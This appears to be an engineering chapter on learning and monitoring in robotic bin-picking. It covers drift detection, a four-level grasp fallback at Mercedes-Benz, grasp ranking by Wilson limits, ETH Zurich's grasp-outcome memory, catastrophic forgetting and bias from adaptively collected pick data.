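Drift is distribution shift that builds up during operation. A cell that labels its own picks can track its failure rate to look for drift. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) treats this monitoring as a sequential test, like the tests that compare two models after every trial. The method in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) likewise raises an alarm when the error rate rises too far above its normal level, and it limits the chance of a false alarm.

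Suppose 1% of the bracket cell's picks normally fail and the engineers want to detect a rise to 3%. They keep a running score that starts at 1. A failed pick multiplies it by 0.03/0.01 = 3, and a successful one by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98. Whenever the score falls below 1, the software resets it to 1, so that weeks of good picks can't hide a later change. The alarm sounds when the score reaches 10,000. While the failure rate stays at 1%, false alarms come on average at least 10,000 picks apart, or 25 hours of picking. If the rate rises to 3%, the alarm comes after roughly 600 to 700 picks, in less than two hours. These figures assume that failures are independent, so one badly tangled bin could also set off the alarm.

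Engineers can also compare the new images, or the network's features, with those from training. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) recommends statistical tests for this. These tests need no labels and can warn engineers before the first pick fails. The method in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) kept false alarms under control with as few as 30 reference examples, though it was tested on generative AI systems, such as one that writes clinical notes. Many changes in the images do no harm, but common shift detectors raise alarms for those too, according to *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025).

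It helps to watch several signals together:

| What changes | Possible cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Images, but not the failure rate | A new bin liner, different lighting | Nothing yet, but save some of the new images |
| Failure rate, but not the images | Worn finger pads or suction cups | Inspect the gripper before retraining |
| Both | A new delivery or surface finish | Label a few hundred new picks, then recalibrate or retrain |
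| Refusals rise and the failure rate stays flat | The robot leaves the difficult parts | Check what it refuses |

Li and colleagues plan to use their success model to monitor the health of Robin's hardware. If one robot fails much more often than the model predicts, the cause is more likely to be its suction cups than its packages.

### Four levels of fallback at Mercedes-Benz

A refusal is only useful if the robot has something else to try. Töper and colleagues, in a study led by Mercedes-Benz, put a model-based and a model-free method into one system with four levels:

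| Level | Situation | Where the grasp comes from |
|---|---|---|
| I | The software has a reliable pose, and a stored grasp is free | Grasps stored for that part |
| II | The pose is reliable, but every stored grasp is blocked | Contact-GraspNet, applied to the located part |
| III | The software detects a part, but its pose is doubtful | Contact-GraspNet, applied to the detected area |
| IV | The software detects no part | Contact-GraspNet, applied to everything left in the bin |

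Level IV assumes that the bin contains only the wanted part. At Level II the software has the part's pose, so it can convert the new grasp into the part's coordinates and store it for Level I.

The team tested the methods on three automotive parts, with 50 in each bin, using a robot arm with a depth camera and an electric gripper with soft finger pads. They had trained the detector and pose estimator only on simulated images with heavy domain randomisation. The model-based and model-free methods each worked through three bins of each part. When the model-based method found no free grasp, it could take two more images before it had to stop. The combined system worked through five bins of each part with grasps that a person had defined, and five more starting with no stored grasps.

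| Part | Parts cleared, model-based | Grasp success, model-based | Grasp success, model-free | Grasp success, combined, with defined grasps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.3% | 96.1% | 71.4% | 91.9% |
| B | 34.7% | 100% | 29.8% | 83.6% |
| C | 84.7% | 100% | 55.0% | 89.3% |
| All | 50.9% | 99.1% | 45.6% | about 88% |

The model-free method cleared all 450 parts but needed 986 attempts. The combined system cleared all 30 of its bins. With defined grasps, it took about 850 attempts to empty 15 of them, or about seven failures per bin. At 12 seconds each, those failures take less than a minute and a half per bin. The model-based method, which stopped before the hardest grasps, failed only twice in 231 attempts but left an average of 25 parts per bin that someone had to remove.

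Blocked grasps caused most of the model-based method's trouble. In the 15 bins with defined grasps, Level II resolved a deadlock 18 times, Level III once and Level IV three times. Parts near the bin walls caused many of these deadlocks. Some failed grasps also helped by pushing a part into a better position. A plant whose model-based cell often stops should therefore check whether its stored grasps cover parts near the walls before it retrains the detector.

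The fallback takes about 2.4 seconds each time to generate grasps and check 4,096 of them for collisions. Results without defined grasps were better than model-free picking for all three parts but varied widely. Part B remained difficult because the grasp depth it needs varies from place to place, and Contact-GraspNet doesn't predict depth. In rare cases the robot lifted entangled examples of part A, which the team put back by hand.

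#### Ranking grasps by the upper Wilson limit

The system counts the attempts and successes for every stored grasp and calculates the 95% Wilson interval for its success rate. It then chooses the free grasp with the highest upper limit. The upper limit is 1 for any grasp that has never failed, including untried ones. Among these, the system chooses the one with the most successes, and a grasp defined by a person starts with a bonus of two.

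The upper limit makes the ranking optimistic. If the system used the lower limit, an untried grasp would score 0 and the robot would hardly ever try it. The drawback is that an untried grasp ranks above one that held in 99 of 100 attempts, which has an upper limit of 0.998.

The system stops using a grasp at Level I when its upper limit falls below 0.75. For a grasp that has never succeeded, the upper limit simplifies to

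z² / (n + z²), with z² = 3.84

After one failure and no successes, the upper confidence limit on a grasp's success rate is 3.84/4.84 = 0.79, so the system keeps the grasp. After two failures, the limit is 3.84/5.84 = 0.66, which is below the threshold, so the system blocks the grasp and stops learning similar ones (within about 4 mm or 23 degrees). If the first attempt succeeds, the system blocks the grasp only after three failures, because the limit is still 0.79 after two and falls to 0.70 after the third.

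Two failures are weak evidence that a grasp is bad. A grasp that holds 90% of the time has a 1% chance of failing its first two attempts, and one that holds 70% of the time has a 9% chance. Losing a few such grasps matters little if the database has many others, but it could matter if one of them is the only grasp that reaches a part in a corner.

The team estimates that trying newly learned grasps while defined ones were still available lowered the success rate by 0 to 2.6 points. Five bins per part were too few to show whether the ranking raises success in the long run, and the team did not test the system without the ranking.

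### A memory of grasp outcomes

The Mercedes-Benz database learns about one grasp at a time, on one known part. In October 2026, Schiavi and colleagues at ETH Zurich presented a system that also applies each outcome to similar grasps on other objects. A network trained in simulation converts the surface around a candidate grasp into 32 numbers, which are similar for grasps with similar surroundings. The system stores these numbers and the outcome for every simulated grasp. Each real attempt adds another entry, with the outcome labelled from the gripper's finger position, without changing the network's weights.

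To score a candidate, the system finds its 100 nearest entries and adds up their evidence. An entry at distance d counts as

w = ρ · exp(−d² / 0.3)

where ρ is 1 for a simulated grasp and 3 for a real one. Let a be the total weight of the successes plus 0.1, and b the total weight of the failures plus 0.9. These are the two parameters of a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe an uncertain success rate, and the score is its mean, a / (a + b). The simulated entries together may count for at most 10, so that real outcomes can overrule them.

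Suppose the simulated neighbours of a grasp on a screwdriver handle reach that limit, with 80% successes. Then a = 8.1, b = 2.9 and the score is 0.74. The robot tries the grasp and the handle slips out, which adds 3 to b:

| Real failures of this grasp | a | b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.1 | 2.9 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 8.1 | 5.9 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 8.9 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 8.1 | 11.9 | 0.41 |

If another grasp scores 0.65, the robot switches to it after the first failure. The failure also lowers the score of a similar grasp with d² = 0.3 from 0.74 to 0.67, because it counts as 3 · e⁻¹ = 1.1 there.

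People can help by demonstrating a grasp without touching the robot, using the keyboard to move a model of the gripper to a good position in the recorded image. The system stores the grasp with the surface around it, looks for similar surfaces in later scenes and proposes the same grasp there.

#### Results in simulation

The simulated tests used 443 objects in ten categories, none of which had appeared in training, with 2,500 test attempts per category. Before adaptation, the system averaged 94.6%. After 100 attempts and at most five demonstrations per category, it averaged 98.1%. With the outcomes of those attempts but no demonstrations, it averaged 97.1%. Fine-tuning another network, EdgeGraspNet, on the same labels added only 0.6 points to its average.

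The fairest comparison leaves out the demonstrations, since EdgeGraspNet received none. Without them, the memory cut failures by almost half (from 5.4% to 2.9%), while fine-tuning cut them by less than a tenth (from 7.1% to 6.5%). Schiavi and colleagues tried only one fine-tuning recipe, so a better one might narrow the gap.

#### Results on the real robot

For the real tests, the robot made up to 50 attempts on each of six sets of objects, and a person gave a demonstration after each failure. The team then measured success in 20 scenes per set:

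| Object set | Before adaptation | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Control set, similar to the training objects | 80.0% | 93.2% |
| Mugs and bowls | 92.7% | 100% |
| Kitchen tools | 77.4% | 91.3% |
| Pliers | 62.5% | 68.3% |
| Screwdrivers | 85.7% | 96.0% |
| Toys | 83.6% | 94.4% |

Each success rate comes from several dozen attempts. Assuming about 60 attempts, the 95% intervals for the control set are 68–88% before adaptation and 84–97% after. For pliers they are 50–74% and 56–79%, which is no evidence of improvement. The evidence that adaptation helps in general is stronger, because success rose in all six sets and also rose from 72.4% to 89.6% in mixed scenes, where the robot used the six memories merged into one.

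The test objects were very probably the ones the robot had practised on, because the paper describes no separate objects for adaptation and the sets are small, with five pliers and seven screwdrivers. The results therefore show that the robot learned to handle particular objects better, which is what a plant with recurring parts needs. They show much less about how well it would handle a screwdriver it had not practised on. The team also excluded stacked and interlocked objects, so the method still needs to be tested in a full bin of parts.

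#### Pliers and other thin tools

Grasps that worked on four of the five pliers tended to fail on the fifth, and vice versa. The memory stores only surface shape, and the pliers were too similar in shape to tell apart, so the results from all five went into the same scores. The robot kept choosing the grasp that worked best on average and kept failing on the fifth. More attempts would not have changed this, but a camera that reads colour or part numbers might, because the system could then store the outcomes separately.

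EdgeGraspNet succeeded on 0% of its grasps of real pliers and screwdrivers, although it had reached 93% on both in simulation. It builds each candidate grasp from a point on the object's side and the direction that side faces. When a thin tool lies on a table, the camera can see very little of its sides. The real depth camera either missed them or smoothed them into a slope that wasn't there, and a finger that closes against such a slope hits the table. The network therefore proposed almost no collision-free grasps, and those few failed. Changing the viewpoint and filtering the depth data did not solve the problem.

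The ETH system avoided this because it also proposed grasps from straight above, which don't depend on the sides. Schiavi and colleagues had added them only to make the training data more varied. A network that scores grasps can choose only from the candidates it is given, so engineers should check those candidates before they collect more labels.

### Updating a memory or retraining the network

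A new entry in the ETH memory takes effect at the next pick, whereas fine-tuning EdgeGraspNet took an hour per category on a graphics card. That delay doesn't matter to a plant that retrains overnight, and *How Amazon trained its robot Robin to sort packages* (Wessling, 2022) reports that Robin's engineers were already retraining every few days in 2022. Forgetting is the more serious difference, because retraining on new data changes weights that the old parts also depend on, and performance on those parts can collapse.

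Karli and Fitzgerald (2026), in *RECALL*, measured this on ten simulated tasks. They collected demonstrations from the moments when a robot model became uncertain, on the five tasks where it did worst, and then continued training it in several ways:

| Training | Success on all ten tasks |
|---|---|
| No further training | 59.8% |
| New demonstrations only | 28.4% |
| New demonstrations only, with a much lower learning rate | 62.8% |
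| New and old demonstrations together | 72.4% |

Training on only the new demonstrations reduced the success rate to 0.4% on the five difficult tasks they were meant to improve. Mixing the old data with the same number of ordinary demonstrations, recorded from the start of each task, gave a success rate of just 60.2%. The demonstrations of difficult moments helped, but only when combined with the old ones.

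How much old data a plant must keep depends partly on the model. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) trained models on simulated tasks one after another. Without old data, even large pretrained models lost about 55 to 75 points on earlier tasks. With 20% of the old data mixed in, they lost almost nothing. With 2%, they lost roughly 10 to 20 points, while small models without pretraining lost 40 to 50.

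The choice of old examples also matters. Du, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Memory Anchors for Continual Robot Learning* that the most important old examples look like the new task but require a different action. Leaving out just this 10% of examples made forgetting more than 4.5 times worse. If a plant adds a bracket with a fragile edge, for example, it should keep its recordings of similar brackets that the robot could safely grip by the same edge. Storing every old pick is simpler, and the disk space costs a small plant almost nothing.

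New examples in a memory can also interfere with earlier ones. When the ETH system learned the ten simulated categories in sequence, success on any earlier category fell by at most 2.4 points. The team then replaced the system's 32-number description with one from a network trained only to predict success. After that change, learning about mugs cut success on bowls from 98.7% to 91.9%, probably because the new description lacked the details that distinguish mugs from bowls.

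Every update needs validation. After retraining, the engineers can test the new network on held-out piles and then alternate it with the old one bin by bin. They should count every kind of failure, since in *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction*, refining the picks reduced missed picks but slightly increased multi-picks. A memory that changes after every pick can't be tested this way. One solution is to collect new entries in a copy, test the copy once a week and keep the previous version in case the new one does worse. The cell then no longer learns instantly, except perhaps by blocking a grasp that has just failed twice.

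### Learning only from picks the model chose

A working cell records outcomes only for the grasps its model preferred, which distorts the records. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proves that when a system tends to repeat whatever has worked so far, the recorded success rate of each option is, on average, at or below its true rate.

Their smallest example has three rounds. A robot tries grasps 1 and 2 once each, then repeats the one that did better, choosing grasp 1 if they tie. If the true success rates are μ₁ and μ₂, the expected error in the recorded rate of grasp 1 is

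−½ · μ₁ · (1 − μ₁) · μ₂

If both grasps really hold 80% of the time, the record for grasp 1 averages 73.6%. A lucky first success leads to more attempts, which pull the average back towards 80%. An unlucky first failure often leads to no further attempts, so the record stays at zero. The Mercedes-Benz rule that blocks a grasp after two failures can produce the same error. Of the grasps that hold 70% of the time, 9 in 100 would fail their first two attempts and stay in the database as useless. According to *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (2026), this kind of data also distorts ordinary confidence intervals. The Wilson limits are a reasonable way to rank grasps, but engineers shouldn't read them as 95% confidence limits on a grasp's true success rate.

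A threshold also leaves a gap in the training data. If the robot skips every pick scored below 93%, the cell's records won't show whether those picks would have held. If the network wrongly gives all shiny brackets a low score, the robot will keep skipping them, and retraining on those records can't correct the error.

The remedy is to let the robot try some picks it would not normally choose, such as Robin's picks away from the centre of packages. In Amazon's six-way comparison, spreading picks over the whole package lowered success from 92.28% to 90.57% under the hand-written rule, but only from 93.73% to 93.10% under the learned ranking. If the bracket cell tried such picks once in every 20 attempts and they failed 1.7 percentage points more often, it would have about six extra failures in a day of 7,200 attempts.

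The software should store the probability with which it chose each grasp. When engineers estimate how well a type of grasp works, they can weight each record by 1 divided by that probability, so a grasp that the robot tried in only one of 20 suitable cases counts 20 times. Weighting cannot make up for grasps that the robot never tries, because their probability is zero.
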